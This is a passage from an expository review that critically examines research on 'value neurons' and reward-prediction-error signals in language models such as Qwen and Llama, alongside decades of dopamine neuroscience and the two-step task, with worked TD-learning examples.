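where τ sets how random the policy is. Xu and colleagues suggest that a capable policy may therefore contain information about value, although they offer this as motivation and not as proof. The formula gives the idea little support. Adding 5 to every action value also adds 5 to the state value, which leaves the policy unchanged. As in the dueling network, choosing well requires only the differences between actions.

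The value probe was a small network with 1,024 hidden units. Its input was the language model's hidden state at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes for each token, and its output was one predicted value. Xu and colleagues trained the probe by TD learning, so that each prediction had to match the next one and the last had to match the reward. Training minimised the sum of the squares of these errors:

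- δ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) at each step of the response
- δ = r − V(s_T) at the end

They preferred this to predicting the reward directly, which a probe might do by picking up fixed features of the question. But TD learning doesn't rule that out. A probe that estimated the question's difficulty and output the same number throughout the response would have almost no TD error until the final step.

Xu and colleagues tested the probe on new questions just before the model began its answer. They measured the AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to solve gets a higher prediction than one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance). They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked ones in steps. The AUC hardly fell, even with 99% of the coordinates removed. They call the remaining coordinates, less than 1% of the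 total, *value neurons*. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1% is about 36 coordinates. The pattern held for mathematics, science questions, coding and instruction-following, and in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families.

The flat curve shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but other coordinates may carry the same information. If the model spread its value estimate redundantly across the hidden state, many other small sets of coordinates would work as well. Training new probes on a random 1% of the coordinates, or on the discarded 99%, would test whether the chosen ones carry more of this information than the rest.

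The predictions were also only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, while ranking the questions by length alone gave 0.62. On the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks, by 0.77 to 0.71 in mathematics and 0.65 to 0.63 in science. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues reported their AUC at the pruning level that worked best. At the end of a response the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the hidden state can reflect the whole solution.

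Many of these coordinates existed before reinforcement learning. The top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen model and in a version later trained by reinforcement learning overlapped by about 44%, compared with 1% expected by chance. This suggests that the coordinates represent something a model learns from predicting text, such as whether it is likely to answer correctly.

### "Dopamine neurons"

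Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect changes in value during a response. They split each response into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution several times from each break. The share of correct finishes estimates the value at that point. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 after it, that paragraph has a TD error of about 0.5, since no reward arrives until the end. The probe predicted these errors from the model's average activity over each paragraph. Again, a small set of coordinates did about as well as the full hidden state. Xu and colleagues named these coordinates *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells associated with reward prediction errors. One of them, coordinate 1,517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

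One advantage of this probe over the value probe is that a question's difficulty alone cannot explain why the signal rises at one paragraph and falls at another, since the difficulty stays the same throughout the response.

The evidence is thin, because Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs whose TD error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1. The probe mostly had to distinguish large improvements from large setbacks. The researchers did not test it on steps that went roughly as expected, where a prediction error should stay near zero. Plots of single responses add little evidence, since two slowly drifting series can match by coincidence, as they did in the striatum studies.

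The measured errors are also based on the model's actual success rate, not its predictions. A coordinate that tracked the quality of the latest paragraph would pass the same test without comparing that quality to an expectation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in a setting closer to the animal experiments, where Llama 3 70B learned simple tasks from its prompt.

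An outside program can use the dopamine probe's signal to improve a model's answers, whether or not the model uses that signal itself. Xu and colleagues had models generate four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when they picked candidates at random.

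### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. The table gives its accuracy after each ablation.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random 1% | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
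| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The next-token neurons came from a probe with the same design, but it predicted the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a pruning method that ranks parts of a network by the size of their weights and activity.

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 also damaged reasoning much more than factual recall. Accuracy fell by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 16.0 on the science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that the model needs these neurons for reasoning and that they are specifically related to reward.

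They name two problems that could undermine this interpretation. The selection may be unstable, so a probe trained on different responses from the same model might pick different coordinates. The value neurons may also overlap with coordinates whose activity is unusually large. Caples and Neuhaus note that the coordinates of a language model's hidden state vary widely in scale, although there is no theoretical reason to expect this. Setting a very large coordinate to zero disturbs every later layer, whatever that coordinate represents.

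A random 1% is a weak control for this second problem. If five coordinates in a layer were extremely large, a random 1% would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. The next-token probe is a better control because it would probably have picked the same coordinates as the value probe if the selection procedure simply favoured large ones. Its choices overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues also removed several kinds of coordinates already known to have unusually high activity or influence. In layer 2, removing the most harmful of these sets lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, far less than removing the value neurons did.

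These controls make it less likely that large activations explain all of the damage, but a few coordinates with large activations could still cause much of it. A researcher could repeat the ablation but leave the value neurons with the largest activations intact, or compare it with ablating other coordinates whose activations are equally large. Replacing each coordinate with its average instead of zero would also help, since that removes information about the current problem but keeps any large constant that later layers rely on.

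### Difficulty, confidence and general damage

The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. A model that could no longer estimate how well it was doing might miss a mistake or continue with a bad approach, but it seems unlikely to solve only 1.2% of the problems unless the ablation had also broken something more basic.

General damage could also explain why factual recall survived. If an ablation makes the model slip on 1 step in 100, a 70-step solution will be free of slips about half the time, while a one-step factual answer will be right almost as often as before. Xu and colleagues also ran the recall test at layer 2, where removing the value neurons did the least harm of the four layers. A fairer comparison would include long tasks that require little judgement about progress, such as copying a table or sorting a long list alphabetically, and other ablations that make the model equally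 bad at predicting ordinary text. If mathematics then suffered only when the value neurons were removed, general damage would be a poor explanation.

Before the answer begins, the probe may be detecting the question's difficulty rather than a value estimate. At that point the model has seen only the question, so its chance of success depends on how hard the question is for that model. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing many attempts at the same question, some of which have gone wrong. A measure of difficulty should be the same for every attempt, but a value estimate should be higher for the attempts that are going well. The AUC of 0.8 at the end of a response does not distinguish between the explanations, because it pools different questions.

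Confidence is harder to separate from value. Under this reward, the expected reward equals the probability of being correct, so no test on these tasks can tell the two apart unless the payoff changes. Researchers could announce before each problem whether a correct answer earns 1 point or 10, like the sign showing the dock's payoff in the robot's building. An estimate of expected reward should change with the announcement, while a confidence signal should not. More drastically, they could train a model with a reward for wrong answers. A deliberately wrong answer would then have a high value, even though the model would have little confidence in its truth.

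Neither result would show that the model acts on the estimate. To test this, a researcher could raise or lower the activity of the value neurons during a solution instead of deleting them. If the model acts on the estimate, lowering them should make it check its work or change its approach more often, and raising them should make it commit to an answer sooner. If the edits only damaged its reasoning, there would be no reason to expect these opposite effects. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the neurons as a next step. Until such tests succeed, the evidence supports only the claims that the value neurons help predict whether the model will answer correctly and that removing them badly disrupts its reasoning.

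### Single neurons as the unit of search

Researchers in 2026 are also debating whether to look for concepts in single neurons. Most of them mean neurons in a language model's MLP layers, whereas Xu and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state, so the debate bears on their work only indirectly. Each MLP neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. A single MLP neuron can therefore change thousands of coordinates, and each coordinate adds up contributions from many neurons.

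In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata counts positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one Qwen model have one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as one job. For years, most researchers had thought that MLP neurons mixed unrelated concepts too much to be worth studying individually, a view that Cammarata argues rested on misread evidence.

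In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

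A network whose neurons are interpretable need not have a neuron for value. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, each with an understandable connection to the fact. A value estimate could also be spread across many neurons, with some responding to a contradiction, others to a neat intermediate result, and none to value itself. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe may likewise be better at reading a value estimate, even if neurons are better for finding out where the estimate comes from.

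A value estimate also has to distinguish a 40% chance of success from a 60% chance. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is extreme, and that short descriptions of neurons predict strong activity best. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Single neurons may therefore be a good place to look for a signal that something has gone badly wrong, but less promising for finding a graded estimate.

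The search may be harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

The main alternative is to use a linear probe to look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates. However, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Anyone who edits a supposed value direction should therefore test several strengths, because doubling the strength may do something other than double the model's estimate of its chances.

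## Reward prediction errors in dopamine neurons and in a language model

Value estimates change gradually, so any signal that drifts can be mistaken for one. A reward prediction error should be easier to recognise, because it rises and falls within seconds in a pattern that few other signals share. Recordings in the 1990s showed that pattern in dopamine neurons, and prediction errors became the leading theory of what those neurons signal. Neuroscientists now dispute whether the signal is a prediction error and whether it changes what the animal does next, both of which once seemed to follow from the match. Both questions also apply to a language model in which researchers have reported a similar signal.

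### The pattern to look for

Suppose an animal hears a tone, waits through a short pause and then gets juice worth 10. The tone and the pause each start with a value of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each error changes a value by half the size of the error (η = 0.5). Tones come rarely and at random, so the value of the time before them can stay at 0. The table gives the TD error at each moment.

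| Trial | Tone sounds | Pause begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after learning | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

On trial 1, the juice is a complete surprise, and its error of 10 raises the value of the pause to 5. On trial 2, the start of the pause therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of the tone to 2.25. The error at the juice is now 10 − 5 = 5. On trial 3, the tone produces an error of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2. Eventually the tone is worth 9 and the pause 10, and the only remaining error occurs when the tone sounds. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −10 at the time it was due.

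A prediction error therefore rises for an unexpected reward, moves to the cue that predicts the reward, and dips when an expected reward does not come. More strictly, it must also depend on both the old value and the new one. If a second tone brings juice only half the time, the value of the pause after it settles at an average of 5 and the value of the tone at 4.5. The error is then 4.05 when the tone sounds, followed by 5 if juice arrives or −5 if it does not. The more reliable tone produces a larger response when it sounds and a smaller one when juice arrives. A neuron that tracked value would stay active through the pause, and a neuron that tracked only reward would respond equally to juice after either tone.

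In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague matched this pattern to recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came first, the burst followed the cue instead of the juice. When the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped below its usual rate around when the juice was due. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, Starkweather and Uchida call the correspondence with TD learning exceptional.

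The match relied on an assumption about how the monkey divides up time. The original model split each cue into a chain of separate moments, and later work questioned whether that was adequate (Gershman, 2017). The TD formula assigns values to states but does not specify what the animal treats as a state. Two TD learners that divide the same experience into different states can predict different dopamine responses, and much of the later dispute is about how the animal makes that division.

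### Errors computed from inferred states

Sometimes the animal cannot see the relevant state. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) gave 11 mice the same odour before either a small (1 microlitre) or a big (10 microlitre) drop of sugar water. The drop size stayed the same for five trials and then could change. After long training, the experimenters occasionally included a block of intermediate-sized drops.

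A learner with a single value for the odour should produce a larger error for a larger drop. A learner that infers which kind of block it is in will probably take a 4-microlitre drop as a sign of a small block, so the next 4-microlitre drop is better than expected. It will probably take an 8-microlitre drop as a sign of a big block, so the next 8-microlitre drop is worse than expected. On the second trial of these blocks, the dopamine response did not rise steadily with the size of the drop, and a TD model that used inferred states fitted it better than one that did not. After that trial, the mice licked more in anticipation of the smaller in-between drops and less in anticipation of the larger ones, which state inference also predicts.

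*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) extends this to a two-armed bandit task, where the mice had to choose between two arms. Models that updated beliefs about which arm was currently the better one fitted both the choices and the dopamine measurements more closely than models that did not.

### A prediction error that does not change the next choice

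If dopamine carries prediction errors and prediction errors update values, altering dopamine when a reward arrives should alter the next choice. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) tested this in mice using a two-step task in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*.

A mouse first poked its nose into a left or a right port. Each choice lit one of two further ports, "up" or "down", with one lighting 80% of the time and the other 20%. Poking the lit port sometimes gave water. In some blocks the up port gave water with probability 0.8 and the down port with probability 0.2, in others the reverse, and in neutral blocks both gave water half the time. Because the two probabilities moved in opposite directions, water from the up port was also evidence that the down port was currently unlikely to give water.

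The experimenters recorded dopamine signals in 18 mice. The animals' choices fitted two strategies about equally well, model-based planning and latent-state inference, but the strategies predict different dopamine responses. A standard planner stores a separate value for each port, so water from the up port shouldn't change its value for the down port. A mouse that infers a hidden condition should also lower its expectation for the down port. When a mouse got water at one port and landed at the other on the next trial, its dopamine response to arriving there was smaller. Dopamine therefore reflected a value that the mice had inferred for a port they had not just visited.

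In the nucleus accumbens, the signal also met the stricter requirement. A higher value for the port raised dopamine when the port lit up and lowered it when the outcome came. This reversal was weaker in the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region that contains the cell bodies of these dopamine neurons. The prediction error was one of several components of the signal, since dopamine also followed the recent rate of reward throughout each trial and changed briefly with movements to one side.

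Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used a new group of mice for the intervention. Seven had a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so light from an implanted fibre made the neurons fire. Five control mice lacked the protein. On a quarter of trials, the light came on either just after the first choice or at the outcome. Light after the first choice made the mice with the protein more likely to repeat that choice. Light at the outcome had no detectable effect on their next choice, although natural dopamine responses were largest at that moment.

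If dopamine at the outcome had taught the mice what a port was worth, the extra burst should have acted like a water reward and made them choose the side that usually led to that port more often. The data were about 20 times more likely if stimulation had no effect on choices than if it acted like a reward. The light was strong enough to affect behaviour, since the same mice poked a port repeatedly to receive it, and light at the outcome made them start the next trial sooner. Silencing dopamine neurons at the outcome in another seven mice did not affect choices either, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of no effect. In a simpler task, the same silencing made mice less likely to repeat an action they had just taken.

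### The network model that reproduces the result

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used a two-part neural network to show how both findings could be true. The first part, a recurrent network representing the frontal cortex, receives the current observation and the previous action and learns to predict the next observation. Reward prediction errors do not train it. Its activity feeds a second network, which represents the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum). The second network has an actor and a critic, and TD errors train both.

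To predict whether a port will deliver a reward, the recurrent network has to retain information about which port has delivered rewards recently. Its activity therefore comes to track the hidden condition, even during the first choice, before that information is needed. The actor learns a suitable first choice for each condition. After the researchers froze all the weights, the network still switched sides when the rewards switched, because each outcome changed the recurrent activity.

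They simulated a burst of dopamine as a positive TD error that changed the weights of the second network. A burst after the first choice strengthened that choice in that situation, so the network repeated it more often on the next trial. A burst at the outcome strengthened "poke the up port when the up port is lit", which doesn't affect the choice between left and right on the next trial. The model matched the mice in both cases. It also lowered the value of one port after a reward at the other.

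This model does have a prediction error, and the network could not have learned the task without it. The error acts slowly, over training, while reward changes the next choice because it carries information about the hidden condition. Prediction error and reward have similar roles in Wang's bandit network, although there reward also trained the recurrent part.

The model shows that one mechanism can produce the data, but not that the mouse brain uses it. Its first version learned equally from rewards and missing rewards, whereas the mice learned mostly from rewards. The researchers removed this difference by blanking the recurrent network's input on every step without a reward. The mice had also trained for four to six weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether dopamine at the outcome would affect the choices of a mouse still learning the task.

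The experiment implies that raising or lowering a genuine prediction error in an artificial network may not change the next choice. If an intervention on a suspected prediction error has no effect on that choice, this is therefore only weak evidence that the signal is something else. Similarly, activity that matches the pattern of a prediction error is only weak evidence about what the signal does.

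### A rival account based on causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made a more radical challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn by looking backwards. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for what came before and learns how often a particular cue precedes the reward. It can then use Bayes' rule to work out the forward prediction, which is how often the reward follows the cue:

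P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose juice comes only after a tone, but only one tone in ten brings juice. The backward probability, P(cue | reward), is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the forward probability, P(reward | cue), is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In this account, dopamine signals whether an event is worth finding a cause for, either because it matters in itself or because the animal has learned that it causes something that does. This quantity is called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

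In simulations, ANCCR reproduced the classic dopamine responses to the size and probability of rewards, along with several standard results about how cues compete. The familiar pattern therefore cannot decide between the theories. Jeong and colleagues looked for situations where the predictions differ and ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Five of them convey the approach:

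- Mice with no experience of the apparatus received drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. The first drops were the least expected, so a prediction error should have shrunk with experience. The dopamine response grew in every mouse.
- In the same experiment, a drop that came sooner than expected should have produced the larger error. The response was larger after longer waits.
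- After mice had learned that sugar water followed a tone by 3 seconds, the experimenters lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but the response to the tone did not fall significantly, as discounting would require.
- Sometimes a second tone sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the reward from the first. A conventional TD model treats the second tone as a sign that the first reward has failed to come and predicts a dip. The researchers saw a weaker but positive response.
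- Two cues came in sequence before a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Conventional TD learning predicts that the mice should not learn. All of them did.

The last result is harder to dismiss than the others because it concerns what dopamine does, not only what it correlates with. But all these predictions depend on how the TD model divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every choice of states, and add that unlimited freedom in choosing them would make the theory impossible to refute.

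### Replies from prediction-error theorists

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They first taught mice that one odour was followed by water 75% of the time. They then gave one group free water on trials that had previously been blank. Another group got the same amount of added water, but a new odour came before it.

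Anticipatory licking to the original odour declined only in the group with unannounced water, and the dopamine response declined more in that group. The two groups should have behaved alike if the mice relied on either the probability of water without the original odour, which rose from 0 to 0.5 in both groups, or the share of all water that the original odour preceded, which was also the same in both. Qian and colleagues report that ANCCR cannot explain the difference between the groups.

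TD learning can explain why free water between trials weakens the dopamine response to a reward-predicting odour, if the interval between trials has its own value. The error when the odour arrives is γV(odour) − V(interval). With γ = 0.9, an odour value of 9 and an interval value of 0, the error is 8.1. If free water raises the interval's value to 3, the error falls to 5.1, even though the odour predicts reward as reliably as before. When a new odour signals the extra water, much of the expectation can attach to that odour instead of the interval.

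However, this result also depended on the choice of states. A TD model without states for the interval predicted no change in either group, while one that kept perfect time predicted a decline in both. Qian and colleagues needed a model between these two, so they could be accused of choosing its states to fit the data. Their best answer is that recurrent networks trained by TD learning developed similar states without anyone specifying them. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, interpreted the findings as reaffirming that dopamine signals TD errors. By contrast, after a similar experiment with rats, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* that the causal account fitted better than standard reinforcement learning.

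### The newest experiments on dopamine

Two papers from 2026 present new problems for TD learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone preceded sugar water and varied the gap between trials. Mice needed about 94 pairings to learn with 60 seconds between trials and about 9 with 600 seconds, so the total time to learn was about the same. With the longer gap, dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about 3.6 pairings instead of 36.

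The proportion held for intervals from 30 to 600 seconds but not for an hour, where mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3. Learning depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When only half of the tones brought sugar water, mice needed about 45 rewards to learn instead of roughly 90.

ANCCR predicts this scaling because it updates an association only when a reward comes and weights each update by the time since the last reward. Burke and colleagues tried many settings of a TD model that also assigned values to the gaps, and none produced the scaling. The rule could be added to a TD model as an extra assumption, and a TD model with its learning rate scaled this way approximately fitted the behaviour. The finding counts against TD learning as a complete theory of how animals learn, but it does not directly show what dopamine bursts signal.

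A second result in the same paper concerns the signal more directly. In the worked example, the pause gains value before the tone. By trial 3 the tone produces an error of only 2, but withholding the juice would already produce one of −7.5. Dopamine dips when the reward is withheld should therefore appear no later than responses to the cue. In mice that received a reward half the time, dopamine responses to the cue appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and dips only after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a TD model could explain the delay if animals learned the timing of a reward only after learning that it was coming.

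The other paper, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), concerns forgetting. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar water half the time. One group then heard A alone, without reward, until they stopped licking in response to it. When the rewards returned, these mice relearned A quickly, so some memory had survived. A second group heard A without reward, mixed with trials in which B still brought sugar water. These mice relearned A as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it.

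ANCCR predicts the difference because only rewards that come without A can weaken the backward association between reward and A. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the mice kept their memory of A and relearned it quickly. Some prediction-error models explain the first two groups by assuming that the animal infers a new hidden context and protects its old memory. To test this explanation, the researchers played A alone to another group for five days and only then gave those mice rewards with B. These mice relearned A slowly, which contradicts the idea that the context inferred during the unrewarded days determines whether the memory survives. A recurrent network trained on prediction errors, the general approach Qian and colleagues used, also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

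Other work suggests roles for dopamine outside the standard theory. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons helped rats associate a cue with the event that followed, without giving the cue any value. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* proposes that dopamine sets how strongly an animal learns from an error and does not carry the error itself. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) finds that licking tracks the dopamine response to a cue more closely than it tracks the cue's value, which suggests that dopamine drives the behaviour directly.

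The match between dopamine activity and TD errors is no longer enough to infer that dopamine neurons implement the simple TD algorithm. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does behave like an error relative to inferred expectations in several tasks, including the strict test of old and new value. ANCCR explains some learning data that TD models have so far matched only with added assumptions, but it failed the test with the announced rewards. Most of the experiments supporting it come from one laboratory and its collaborators.

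### A similar signal in Llama

Demircan and colleagues looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They gave it a simple game as a written record of moves and points. The first move, left to an apple or right to an orange, earned no points. A second choice of left or right then earned a fixed number of points and ended the episode. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven episodes. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only from the record in its prompt. It often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed close to chance.

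The researchers then compared three models of how Llama chose. For each model they summed −ln p over Llama's choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice Llama made. A lower total means a better fit. A Q-learning model scored 2729. A myopic learner, whose discount factor of zero meant it valued only immediate points, scored 2864. A model that predicted Llama would repeat its most frequent past choices scored 5745, worse than guessing.

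The myopic learner has no basis for its first choice, because neither option earns points immediately. Q-learning's better fit therefore shows that Llama took the later points into account. But the difference in fit is modest. A gap of 135 over roughly 5,000 choices means that the Q-learning model gave Llama's typical choice a probability only 2 or 3% higher than the myopic model did.

Demircan and colleagues searched Llama's activity with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, seeing an apple adds the pattern (1, 1, 0), and a good result adds (0, 1, 1). The hidden state (2, 5, 3) then contains twice the first pattern and three times the second. Both patterns add to the middle coordinate, 5, but an autoencoder that has learned them can recover the amount of each,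 2 and 3.

The autoencoder learns the patterns from examples. An encoder turns the hidden state h into feature activities, setting any negative ones to zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding patterns to rebuild h. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features. The penalty encourages reconstructions that use few features. Training does not use rewards or TD errors.

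Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. To produce large errors, they included two variants of the game in the training data in which the points or the destinations changed halfway. They compared every feature with the TD errors of their Q-learning model. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variation with the TD error. In example games, the feature jumped when a move led somewhere new or earned an unexpected number of points.

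Next, before each choice, they replaced the hidden state in layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the TD feature set to zero. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices fitted the Q-learning model less well. The fit did not drop when they instead zeroed the layer 34 feature that had the lowest correlation with TD errors. When they set the TD feature to −10, the features in later layers correlated much less with action values and TD errors.

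In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. They became significantly worse when the researchers switched off four features with correlations of at least 0.75.

### Other explanations for the Llama feature

The behavioural fit does not establish that Llama learned by TD errors. The original two-step task relies on rare transitions to distinguish planning from other strategies, but in this version each first move always led to the same fruit. A planner would therefore settle on the same route as a Q-learner, and so would a program that copied the moves from the highest-scoring episode in the prompt, which requires neither values nor errors. Demircan and colleagues did not compare Q-learning with either alternative.

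The correlation of 0.58 is also the highest among many features. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, and although only a few dozen were active in a typical layer, the 80 layers together supply thousands of candidates. The researchers averaged the TD error over the last four moves because this fitted the behaviour and the activity well. Both choices raise the correlation. Choosing the feature and the averaging window on half of the games and reporting the correlation on the other half would correct this.

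Averaging also brings back the problem of drift. Neighbouring values of the averaged error share three of their four moves, so the series changes more slowly than a true TD error. Drift peculiar to a single game should largely cancel out across many independent games, but a trend common to all of them will not. In every game, errors tend to start large and shrink as the player learns. A feature that followed the length of the record, or how settled the play had become, would share that trend. Comparing the feature with the TD errors from other games would measure how much of the 0.58 comes from the shared trend. In the grid experiment, Demircan and colleagues did compare the features with errors from an agent trained on random rewards, and the correct errors matched better in most layers.

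Surprise is another possible explanation. Unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad results have opposite TD errors but can be equally surprising, and a model trained to predict text would be expected to represent surprise. Novelty can resemble reward even in the brain. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response changed as the mice got used to them.

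Demircan and colleagues tested surprise only in a third experiment, which had no rewards. Llama read a long sequence of words produced by a random walk around a network of 15 points and had to predict the next word. Its features correlated at up to 0.60 with the TD errors of a learner building a successor representation, and at only 0.18 with surprise. But the TD errors were averaged over the whole history, while surprise was measured at single steps, so a slowly changing feature would match the TD errors better whatever it represented. Switching off the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the highest possible was 25%), so the feature did matter for prediction. Because the experiment had no rewards, however, this result cannot show that the feature carries errors about reward.

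The original game would allow a direct test. If a player expects 6 points, getting 9 and getting 3 should move a TD feature in opposite directions and a surprise feature in the same direction. The moment the fruit appears would be even more informative, because no points arrive then. A TD feature should rise when the player reaches the better fruit, but only while the player does not yet expect to reach it.

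Switching the feature off shows that Llama's behavior depended on whatever information the feature carried. But the control was weak, because the feature least correlated with TD errors may have hardly affected anything. A better control would remove features that are just as active and change the hidden state just as much, but track something else, such as which fruit is in view. Forcing the feature to −10 is harder to interpret, since the encoder never produces negative activity and the effect may have come from putting Llama in a state it would not normally enter.

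A more specific test would be to raise the feature after one outcome and lower it after another. If Llama learns from the feature as a Q-learner does from its errors, it should come to prefer the move that preceded the increase and avoid the one that preceded the decrease. A null result would not rule out that the feature is an error signal. Llama may take the points directly from its prompt, as the mice apparently took information directly from the water, and changing an error signal would then have no effect on the next move.

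## The two-step task and the strategies that imitate planning

The original two-step task, unlike the version that Llama played, can separate planning from model-free learning because a first choice sometimes leads to the less likely of two places. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed it to measure how far people choose by planning and how far by repeating whatever has been rewarded. An older test, outcome devaluation, changes the value of an outcome only once. In the two-step task, the rewards change throughout, so every trial provides evidence. The task became very popular, but researchers have since found that some strategies can pass it without planning and that some planners seem to fail it.

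### How the task separates planning from repetition

A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b the other 30%, and choosing B does the reverse. Each state offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slightly after every trial, staying between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. Daw and colleagues told 17 volunteers that the odds of reaching each state would stay fixed, but not which symbol usually led where. Each volunteer played 201 trials.

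The most informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose that every value is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and, for simplicity, each state offers only one symbol. The player chooses A, reaches b by the rare transition and receives a reward of 1.

A model-free learner credits the action it took:

Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The value of B stays at 0.5, so the learner will probably choose A again. A model-based learner credits state b instead. The value of b rises to 0.75, the value of a stays at 0.5, and the learner evaluates each first choice by where it leads:

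- Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

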